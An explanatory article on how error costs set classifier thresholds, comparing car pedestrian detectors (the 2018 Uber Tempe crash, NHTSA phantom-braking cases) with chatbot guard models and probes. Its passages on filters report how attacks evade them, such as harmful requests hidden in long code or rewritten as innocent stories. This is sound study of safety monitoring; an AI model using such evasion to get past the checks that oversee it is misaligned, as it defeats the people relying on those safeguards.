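# Missed pedestrians, phantom braking, harmful outputs and over-refusal: how error costs set the thresholds of perception and harm classifiers

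## Thresholds, error costs and operating points

Many automated safety systems reduce a situation to one number and act when that number passes a set value, the threshold. A car with automatic emergency braking scores the shapes ahead of it and brakes when one looks enough like a pedestrian in its path. A chatbot's filter scores each message and blocks it if it looks enough like a request for something forbidden, such as help with breaking into a computer network. Both systems sometimes act when they shouldn't and sometimes fail to act when they should. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Much of the vocabulary for this trade-off dates from the Second World War, when radar engineers had to describe how well an operator could tell an enemy object from noise, and it applies about equally well to cars and chatbots.

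### Two systems that act on a score

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car by itself when a collision seems imminent. A camera, often paired with a radar, covers the road ahead. Software marks the objects in each frame, gives each one a score, tracks them from frame to frame and estimates how long the car will take to reach them. If an object with a high enough score lies in the car's path and the remaining time falls below a limit, the car brakes, usually hard. AEB is meant to act in the second or two before the driver reacts, so it cannot wait until a detection is certain. A person stepping out from behind a parked van is still only partly visible when braking would help most. Braking when no obstacle requires it is called phantom braking, and on a motorway it puts the car at risk of being hit from behind.

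Companies train their chatbots' language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts written to get past that training. So the companies also add filters around the models. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common type, the guard model, a second language model that reads the user's message, alone or with the answer, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. If the verdict is unsafe, the guard model also gives a category, and the service rejects the request or withholds the answer. A second large model can double the running cost, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes, very small classifiers that read the internal activations Google's Gemini model already computes. Social networks run similar models on posts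 and images. The term harm classifier covers all of these, and a wrongly blocked chatbot request is a case of over-refusal.

### The two errors

The system makes a false positive when it acts but should not have, and a miss, or false negative, when it should have acted but did not.

| | Pedestrian detector | Chatbot filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | Brakes for a person in the road | Blocks a request for attack code |
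| False positive | Brakes for a shadow | Blocks a student's question about a past hack |
| Miss | Drives on towards a person | Lets the request for attack code through |
| Correct inaction | Drives on along an empty road | Answers an ordinary question |

Several rates follow from the four outcomes. Recall is the share of truly positive cases on which the system acts, such as the fraction of people in the road for whom the car brakes. The miss rate is the share of truly positive cases on which it fails to act. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative cases, such as harmless messages or stretches of empty road, on which the system acts. Precision is the share of the system's actions that were right. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive. The flag rate is the share of all messages that the filter blocks, rightly or wrongly.

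Papers use different names for these quantities. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses "missed-attack rate" for the miss rate and "benign pass rate" for one minus the false-positive rate. Statisticians speak of type I and type II errors, and some use "type I" for whichever error matters more, so in a cancer test it can mean a missed tumour.

An average false-positive rate can also hide large differences between types of prompt. HERALD, the research filter in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts on average over seven benchmarks. The rate is zero on maths problems and code, but it ranges from 2.9% to 6.1% on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, depending on the underlying language model. Of the seven benchmarks, Alpaca is probably the closest to what people type into a chatbot.

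### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The operating point is the point on the curve for the threshold the system uses.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use a simulation simple enough to work through by hand. Harmless cases get scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, harmful cases get scores that follow a bell curve centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. Normal-distribution tables give these operating points:

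| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 10% |

A filter on mass traffic has to work in the regime of the last row, where a classifier that does well in the first row is nearly useless. Single-number summaries of a curve tend to obscure this difference. The study *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives an example from a real chatbot filter. On 970 prompts, Jev's best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, is a high 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60. But that threshold may not be the one that lets the fewest harmful answers through at a tolerable rate of refusals. Jev also gives very high scores to nearly all the prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so the threshold hardly affects the result there. It matters a great deal on a harder set, so a developer who tested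 only on AdvBench would overestimate how robust the filter is.

### A threshold from the costs

If the designer can put a cost on each error, the threshold follows from a few lines of algebra. Let $p$ be the probability that the case in hand is truly positive, $C_{miss}$ the cost of a miss and $C_{fp}$ the cost of a false positive. Holding back goes wrong with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{miss}$. Acting goes wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{fp}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when

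$$p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{fp}$$

and solving for $p$ gives the threshold

$$t^* = \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{miss}}.$$

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false positive, the threshold is $t^* = 1/(1+99)$, or 1%, so the system should act even when there is almost a 99% chance that nothing is wrong. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, the default in much off-the-shelf software.

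The standard reference for this rule is Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan describes a bank that refuses a large card payment, even though it is most likely legitimate, because the rare fraud would cost much more than an annoyed customer. He also allows for costs when the decision is correct. For example, an emergency stop for a real pedestrian still carries some risk from the traffic behind. $C_{miss}$ then becomes the extra cost of not acting, compared with acting, when the pedestrian is there, and $C_{fp}$ the extra cost of acting, compared with not acting, when nobody is there. Only the ratio between the two matters, so the designer does not need to price either error in money.

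The ratio of error costs can change from case to case. In Elkan's example, the bank's loss from a fraud depends on the size of the payment. A car's phantom stop at walking pace is a nuisance on an empty street but may be a disaster with a lorry ten metres behind. If the lorry makes a false positive ten times as costly, the 1% threshold above rises to about 9%. The formula therefore gives a threshold for each situation, and a single fixed value is a compromise between them.

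All of this assumes that $p$ is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 30 in 100 of the cases that score 30% turn out to be positive. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks and found that most were poorly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.4 percentage points for the best-calibrated model on user messages and 11.4 for the best on answers. A gap above 10 usually counts as poor. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Under jailbreak attacks, one guard model still classified prompts very well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration gap reached 34.9 points. A developer who sets the threshold of such a model to a computed $t^* = 1\%$ has little reason to expect the intended operating point.

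Liu and colleagues show that rescaling the scores afterwards narrows the gap. The alternative is to set the threshold without probabilities. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that the threshold with the lowest total error cost can be found by searching labelled examples, and that the scores only have to rank riskier cases higher. This method still requires a cost for each type of error.

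### A threshold from a budget

Often nobody can specify the error costs. There is no agreed way to weigh a successful cyberattack against some number of irritated programmers, or a pedestrian's death against needless stops across a fleet. In the Neyman-Pearson approach, named after a classical method of hypothesis testing, the designer instead sets an upper limit on one error rate, then picks the classifier and threshold that minimize the other error rate within that limit. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, write that this approach differs from the cost-based one because it doesn't require specifying costs. In the bell-curve example, a 5% limit on false positives puts the threshold at 1.64, and as a result the classifier misses 36% of harmful cases.

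The cost formula suits problems like card fraud, where both errors can be measured in the same units and past cases give decent probability estimates. A budget suits problems where a regulator or customers' tolerance sets a limit on one error and the cost of the other is hard to estimate. Chatbot companies tend to put the limit on refusals. For example, the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. For road vehicles, the acceptance criteria in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, play a loosely similar role.

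A threshold that keeps false positives within a limit on a sample of harmless cases often breaks that limit on new cases. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the harmless cases in the sample triggered an action. In about half of the data sets, the true false-positive rate was above 5%, because a threshold fitted exactly to the sample is as likely to land on the wrong side of the limit as on the right one. Their remedy is to hold back some harmless cases, rank them by score, and set the threshold high enough that the chance of breaking the limit stays below a chosen level. The binomial formula behind this method sets a minimum sample size. For a 5% limit and a 5% chance of breaking it, at least 59 held-back cases are needed. For a 0.05% limit, the same formula requires about 6,000, and with so few the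 threshold has to be the highest score that any held-back case received, which lowers recall.

A budget still implies a judgement about costs. Anyone who runs a calibrated filter at a threshold of 1% is acting as though a miss cost 99 times as much as a false positive, whatever reason they give for the setting. Tian and Feng use this link to solve budget problems by turning them into cost problems.

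### What rarity does

Both methods can give surprising results when the thing to detect is rare. In a toy example with invented numbers, a chatbot handles a million chats, of which 10 are harmful. A filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% catches 9 of the harmful chats and blocks about 500 harmless ones. Its precision is 9 out of 509, or under 2%. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which looks fine in a benchmark table, it would block about 15,000 harmless chats.

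Whether 500 wrong blocks make this a bad filter depends on how harmful the chats it stops are. Compared with no filter, it makes about 56 wrong blocks for each harmful chat it stops. That is worthwhile if the chat would have helped someone build a weapon, but not if it would have produced a rude poem.

Rarity also changes what a score means. Developers usually train classifiers on a mixture with plenty of harmful examples, because a model would learn very little from ten in a million. Elkan gives the correction for moving a probability from one prevalence to another, which is a single multiplication of the odds. Suppose a filter trained on half harmful and half harmless chats gives a message a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. The toy traffic has 100,000 harmless chats for every harmful one, so the odds are divided by 100,000 and the real probability is about 0.009%. To reach the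 1% threshold from the earlier example, the message would need a score of about 99.9%. The correction holds only if harmful and harmless chats look the same in use as they did in training, and attackers work hard to make harmful chats look different.

Some published settings are easy to misread for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives among ordinary requests and 5 on missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates with very different denominators, they do not imply that a wrong block costs ten times as much as a missed attack. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, they would imply that a missed attack costs about 10,000 times as much as a wrong block. The paper does not give the real prevalence, so the cost ratio they imply is unknown. As Ling and Sheng note,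 doubling the prevalence has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss, and a weight on an error rate combines the two.

In driving, a detector runs so often that even a low rate of false detections adds up. In a second toy example, a car's detector processes 10 frames a second and produces one false detection per million frames. A million frames last 100,000 seconds, so the car gets a false detection about every 28 hours of driving. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would together get about 36,000 a day.

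That calculation wrongly treats the frames as independent. Frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a shadow that resembles a person in one will probably resemble a person in the next, and the same shadow may be there again on tomorrow's commute. False detections therefore come in runs. If each run lasts ten frames, an average of one false detection per million frames means one run about every 278 hours, but each run lasts a whole second, long enough to set off the brakes.

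Waiting for a second frame to confirm a detection helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors, two false detections in a row would occur about once in 3,000 years of driving. With real frames, the check removes brief false detections but leaves persistent ones. It also delays the response to a real pedestrian by a tenth of a second. Misses tend to persist too, since a person in dark clothing who is invisible in one frame is likely to stay invisible in the next.

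### Moving along the curve and getting a better one

Changing a classifier's threshold moves its operating point along the same ROC curve, so reducing one type of error increases the other. Kramár and colleagues initially gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5. With the lower weight, the probe design they eventually chose wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary short requests and missed 16.7% of plain attacks. With the higher weight, it wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. The change roughly halved the misses but more than tripled the false positives. They raised the weight because they found the earlier miss rates far too high, so they revised the relative cost of a miss after seeing the results.

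A better classifier has a different curve, and can reduce both errors at once. The simplest probe in the same tests averages its score over the whole input, so a harmful request hidden among hundreds of thousands of words of program code barely changes the average. This probe missed 99% of such attacks. The selected design slides a window of ten tokens, the word fragments in which the model reads text, along the input and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of them. It also missed fewer attacks of every other kind tested and flagged fewer ordinary short requests, although its false-positive rate on very long harmless inputs rose from 0.5% to 1.2%. In the bell-curve example, the equivalent improvement is to move the centre of the harmful cases from 2 to 3, which raises recall from 37% to 75% at the same false-positive rate of 1%.

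Adding a second source of evidence can have the same effect. Suppose a car has two sensors, each with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the car brakes only when both agree, and their errors are independent, recall drops to about 90% while the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%. That is a good trade-off, but it depends mostly on the errors being independent. A camera and a radar have different weaknesses, so their errors are closer to independent than those of two cameras facing the same low sun. The equivalent for chatbots is a cascade, in which a probe settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a full language model. In the Gemini tests, a cascade that passed on about 8% of requests had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, but the error bars are wide enough that the ranking is tentative.

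Improving the trade-off between misses and false alarms helped much less against attackers who adapt. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite each attack as an innocent-looking story, the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as the filter, missed 21% but wrongly flagged about twice as many legitimate security questions as the probe did.

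## The Tempe crash: an automated car that delayed braking to avoid false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an experimental automated driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, and its operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second because the company was concerned about false alarms.

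### The last six seconds

The driving system tracked objects with cameras, radars and a lidar, a roof-mounted sensor that measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and the label determined the object's goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was usually assigned the goal of continuing along it. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.

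Two design choices mattered on Mill Avenue. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and began again. And pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal of crossing the road. The software could still work out from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, but only if it went on labelling her a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. The car recorded the following:

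| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
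| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The sensors kept her in view from then on, but each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. While it kept the same label, vehicle or bicycle, it expected her to continue straight along the next lane. When the label changed, it expected her to stay where she was. Neither prediction put her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was partly in its lane. The software then planned to steer round her to the right, the direction she was walking.

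By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the system classed the situation as an emergency. One second later it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gently. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed from 45 mph mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

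### Action suppression

Uber called the one-second delay action suppression. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the main report, the software classed a situation as an emergency when avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber's stated reason for the delay was that the system might detect hazards that did not exist and make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

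If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay, the software braked up to its limits only when that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Taken literally, these rules were stricter than a one-second delay. They defined an emergency as a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and an obstacle that stays put is even harder to avoid a second later. The car would therefore brake hard after the wait only if the danger had eased, for example because a pedestrian had moved out of the way. Otherwise, it would give an alert and slow down gently.

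The design left the operator to handle persistent dangers. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to step in if a collision was really imminent. The system did not warn her when it began its one-second suppression of braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software alerted her during that second, but according to the NTSB the alert came only at the end of it, 0.2 seconds before impact.

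The cost formula from the previous section makes this reliance on the operator explicit. Let $q$ be the probability that the operator fails to act when the car holds back. A suppressed response to a real hazard then costs $C_{miss}$ only with probability $q$, and the threshold for braking becomes

$$t^* = \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+q\,C_{miss}}.$$

At the earlier cost ratio of 99 to 1, a car without an operator ($q = 1$) keeps its 1% threshold. With an operator who catches 99 hazards in 100, it should wait to brake until the probability of a hazard is about 50%, so tolerating few false alarms would be defensible. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at the bottom of the centre console. With $q$ at 0.34, the threshold drops to about 3%.

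Uber also had reasons to expect a high $q$. Research reviewed by the NTSB finds that people are poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails. If the same holds for braking, suppressing false alarms gives the operator a smoother ride but may make her less watchful. That would raise $q$, even though the decision to suppress them depends on $q$ being low. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log events.

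### Why the Volvo's own brakes were off

The XC90's factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo gave NTSB two technical reasons for this. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could easily misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems requested braking. So the deactivation, unlike the one-second wait, wasn't meant to reduce false alarms.

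Early coverage tended to confuse Uber's own braking rules, which Uber had written with false alarms in mind, with Volvo's factory system. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the first official account, includes Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Some readers thought this referred to the Volvo system. The final report distinguishes the two.

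Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the crash, changing Herzberg's speed and crossing angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got a broadly similar result on a closed course, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

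### Waiting time as a threshold

A score threshold sets how strong the evidence must be before the car acts, and a waiting time sets how long that evidence must last. The wait works like the second-frame check in the previous section, but over many more frames. A longer wait reduces both needless emergency stops and braking for real pedestrians, so its length is an operating point, which Uber set at one second.

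Raising a score threshold misses the hazards that look least like hazards, while delaying braking misses those the car recognises late, even if they are obvious by then. From 43 mph, a car that keeps within Uber's two braking limits needs roughly 40 metres to stop, or about two seconds of travel at that speed. If the software spots a stationary obstacle earlier than that, the car can stop without declaring an emergency, and there is no delay. The delay affects only people who step out suddenly and people whom the software misreads until the last moment.

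In those cases a one-second wait matters, because at 43 mph the car covers 19 metres in a second, and braking at 7 metres per second squared for that long would have taken about 16 mph off its speed. In Tempe, though, removing the wait alone would have helped less than this suggests. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. Because Uber limited how fast braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and it had 1.2. A rough calculation puts the impact speed without the wait somewhere between 31 and 35 mph, against the actual 39. If braking could also have built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes a similar estimate, 24 mph,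 although it wrongly attributes the detection to Volvo's system. The wait, the limit on build-up and the rule against braking just to soften an impact all shifted the operating point towards later or weaker braking, and changing only one of them would probably have helped little.

Uber's gain from the wait is harder to judge because the NTSB report gives no false-alarm rate with or without it, so nobody outside the company can place the two settings on an error trade-off curve. The closest evidence is a list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Needless braking could cause such crashes, but so could an inattentive driver following a car that stops for good reason, and the report doesn't separate the two causes.

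Public reporting can also give developers a reason to raise thresholds. California requires companies testing automated cars to report how often their systems disengage and hand back control. The NTSB cites the criticism that a developer could lower this figure by raising the threshold for disengagement, which would let the car run closer to the limits of what it can handle.

### How the investigators apportioned the blame

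The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

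The investigators did not include action suppression in the probable cause or the contributing factors. They accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since false alarms are expected in a system under development. They objected to combining it with a design that withheld braking when a crash was unavoidable, and formally found that withholding braking in that situation increased the risk of testing on public roads. In separate findings, they criticised Uber for not managing the known limits of its pedestrian classification and for switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it.

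Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, objects that the agency left the driving system out of the contributing factors, and points out that the one-second delay was deliberate. That is a fair criticism of the list, but the list doesn't rank engineering faults, and the timings in the report suggest that the delay was one of the smaller ones. It lasted one second, whereas misclassification used up more than four. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber later replayed the sensor data through new software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before, early enough to prevent the crash.

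Uber's management could have anticipated the misclassification. Its trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to handle jaywalkers, and operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road, yet the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at operators, even though Uber had caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's records therefore gave little support for a low estimate of $q$.

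### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It shortened the suppression period in steps, testing the effect as it went, and then removed it. The new software braked in an emergency even if it could only soften the impact, and it could increase braking faster, with the limit raised from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

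NTSB concluded that changes such as restoring the Volvo system added a layer of protection, and that some of the technical changes could have altered the outcome in Tempe. Its one recommendation to Uber was to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* now lists that recommendation as closed. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, reports that the agency closed it with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", which the agency's then chairman, Robert Sumwalt, agreed was rare. The rating covers how the company manages risk, not the braking rules.

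The only evidence on the braking rules is Uber's own account. The company told the investigators that false alarms and needless hard braking had not increased since it removed the wait. That could mean the wait had done little to prevent them, or that better tracking had made it unnecessary. Both are plausible, but tests on a one-mile loop at 25 mph don't show what would happen at 45 mph, the car's speed in Tempe.

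## Phantom braking: how US investigators weighed false positives

Uber's needless braking affected a small test fleet with a paid operator in each car. Needless braking in cars on general sale affects ordinary owners, who in the United States can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Since 2022 the agency has investigated unwanted braking in Tesla and Honda cars, Daimler trucks and the self-driving cars of Zoox, a robotaxi company. The investigation with the fewest reports led to a recall, while the one with by far the most did not.

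A case starts in NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation as a preliminary evaluation, in which staff gather complaints and ask the manufacturer for data. If concerns remain, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis and, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*, examines the vehicles themselves. Preliminary evaluations rarely lead to a forced recall, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking*, but manufacturers often recall vehicles while one is under way. At each stage, investigators consider whether the alleged defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, so a car that brakes for shadows has a safety defect only if the braking is dangerous enough.

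| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Crashes | Injury incidents | Outcome or latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
| Daimler trucks, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | 2.99 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis, April 2024 |
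| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |
| Zoox | 258 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Recall, March 2025 |

Most of these figures come from NHTSA's case summaries. For the CR-V and Accord, Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* gives the fleet size, and Daily Hornet's *93 Injuries Linked to Honda CR-V and Accord Phantom Braking* gives the total number of reports, which NHTSA left blank in its text.

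### Tesla: 25,900 reports and no collisions

NHTSA opened the Tesla case on 16 February 2022 with a notice titled *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), in which it reported 354 complaints and estimated the fleet at 416,000 cars. Owners had sent the complaints over nine months, and some said the braking happened repeatedly in a single drive (Autoblog, 2022). Tesla had already recalled nearly 12,000 cars for a similar problem.

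NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. By then the investigation had grown to cover 695,000 cars, and the agency had 1,182 complaints from owners and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or 25,900 incidents without the duplicates. According to the closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), these incidents all involved cars with a driver-assistance function switched on: Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, or Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, which also steer. The case, the largest phantom-braking case of the group, was not about automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA treated as a separate system because it monitors the road whether or not those functions are on and gives audible and visual warnings when it steps in.

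Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. These decelerations range from about 1.5 metres per second squared (10 mph over three seconds), which is gentle braking, to about 9 (20 mph in one second), which is above the limit of 7 that Uber set for its test cars. NHTSA did not report how many events fell near either end.

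Many drivers reported the braking on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the road surface. In mid-2021 Tesla had switched these cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with that change. This does not establish that the change caused the braking, but a causal link is plausible. A shadow can look like an object to a camera, but radar does not detect it, so a car that needs both sensors to agree would ignore most shadows.

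Radar also produces false positives. Trucking Dive reported that drivers of Daimler trucks complained of braking as they approached bridges and overhead signs. In a letter to Honda, NHTSA (2022) asked about bridges, railway crossings, steel plates and guard rails, all of which can return a strong radar echo.

Tesla released two firmware updates in February and March 2022 aimed at the unexpected slowing. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first months of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The cars had stayed in their lanes, none had come to a complete stop, and the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. The agency noted, as it usually does, that closing a case is not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it kept the right to act later.

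The word "demonstrated" limits the claim to harm that had already shown up. Still, 25,900 incidents without a collision is fairly strong evidence that collisions are rare. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate is probably below 3 in 25,900, or about one collision per 8,600 reported incidents. This assumes that somebody would have reported a collision and connected it with the braking.

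### How hard the vehicle brakes and what is behind it

The Tesla case has about 75 times as many reports as the Daimler case, but the Daimler case is more serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023), the notice that opened the Daimler case on 26 May 2023, describes 18 complaints about Freightliner Cascadia trucks. Some drivers reported brief, partial braking with little loss of speed, while others reported full braking that stopped the truck in its lane.

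How long a driver behind has to react, and how bad a crash would be, depend heavily on which of these happens. Suppose a car follows another vehicle at 65 mph, one second or about 29 metres behind, and its driver doesn't react. If the vehicle in front loses 15 mph over two seconds, like a typical Tesla in the complaints, and then holds its speed, the car hits it after about 5.3 seconds, going 15 mph faster. If the vehicle in front is a truck that keeps braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car hits it after about 3.4 seconds, going 38 mph faster.

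Daimler told NHTSA that in the vast majority of cases the braking is very short and slows the truck by about 5 mph. If that is right, most of Daimler's false positives are milder than Tesla's. But the risk comes from the few events in which a truck stops on a highway, so the typical event is a poor guide to it. By October 2025, when NHTSA upgraded the case in *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), it had 24 reports involving a crash and 13 involving an alleged injury.

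NHTSA's research centre also drove a Cascadia towards a steel trench plate, the kind that road crews lay over a hole, and the truck braked hard when it detected the plate. Daimler objected that the plate did not represent real driving, but the later US braking standard for cars includes pass/fail tests for this type of false activation.

In a separate recall of newer trucks, mostly from the 2026 model year, Daimler had to correct software that could let emergency braking slow the truck hard without turning on the brake lights, Land Line reported. Drivers behind react to brake lights, so without them even a justified stop is dangerous.

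### Whether the driver can override

NHTSA noted in the summary that closed the Tesla case that drivers typically ended the unwanted slowing by pressing the accelerator. By then it had already asked Honda and Daimler detailed questions about overrides. In *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), NHTSA asked Honda to list everything that cancels the braking, with the minimum thresholds and durations, and to say whether a driver must fully release the accelerator before pressing it can work. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), it asked Daimler the same questions and also how far the pedal has to travel.

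With cruise control on, the driver's foot is usually off the accelerator, so pressing it is a clear instruction to override the braking. Emergency braking can start while the driver is already pressing the accelerator, so the software has to distinguish ordinary driving from a deliberate override. If the driver must lift off and press again, the vehicle keeps slowing in the meantime.

In the cost formula, an override does for false positives what Uber's operator was supposed to do for misses. Let $r$ be the probability that the driver fails to cancel a needless stop in time. If a cancelled stop costs nothing, the threshold for braking becomes

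$$t^* = \frac{r\,C_{fp}}{r\,C_{fp}+C_{miss}}.$$

If missing a needed stop is 99 times as bad as making a needless one, as assumed earlier, the braking threshold stays at 1% when drivers never manage to override the brakes. If drivers cancel nine needless stops in ten, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, so the car can brake on weaker evidence. But a driver who presses the accelerator in panic can also cancel a needed stop, and this will happen more often the easier the override is.

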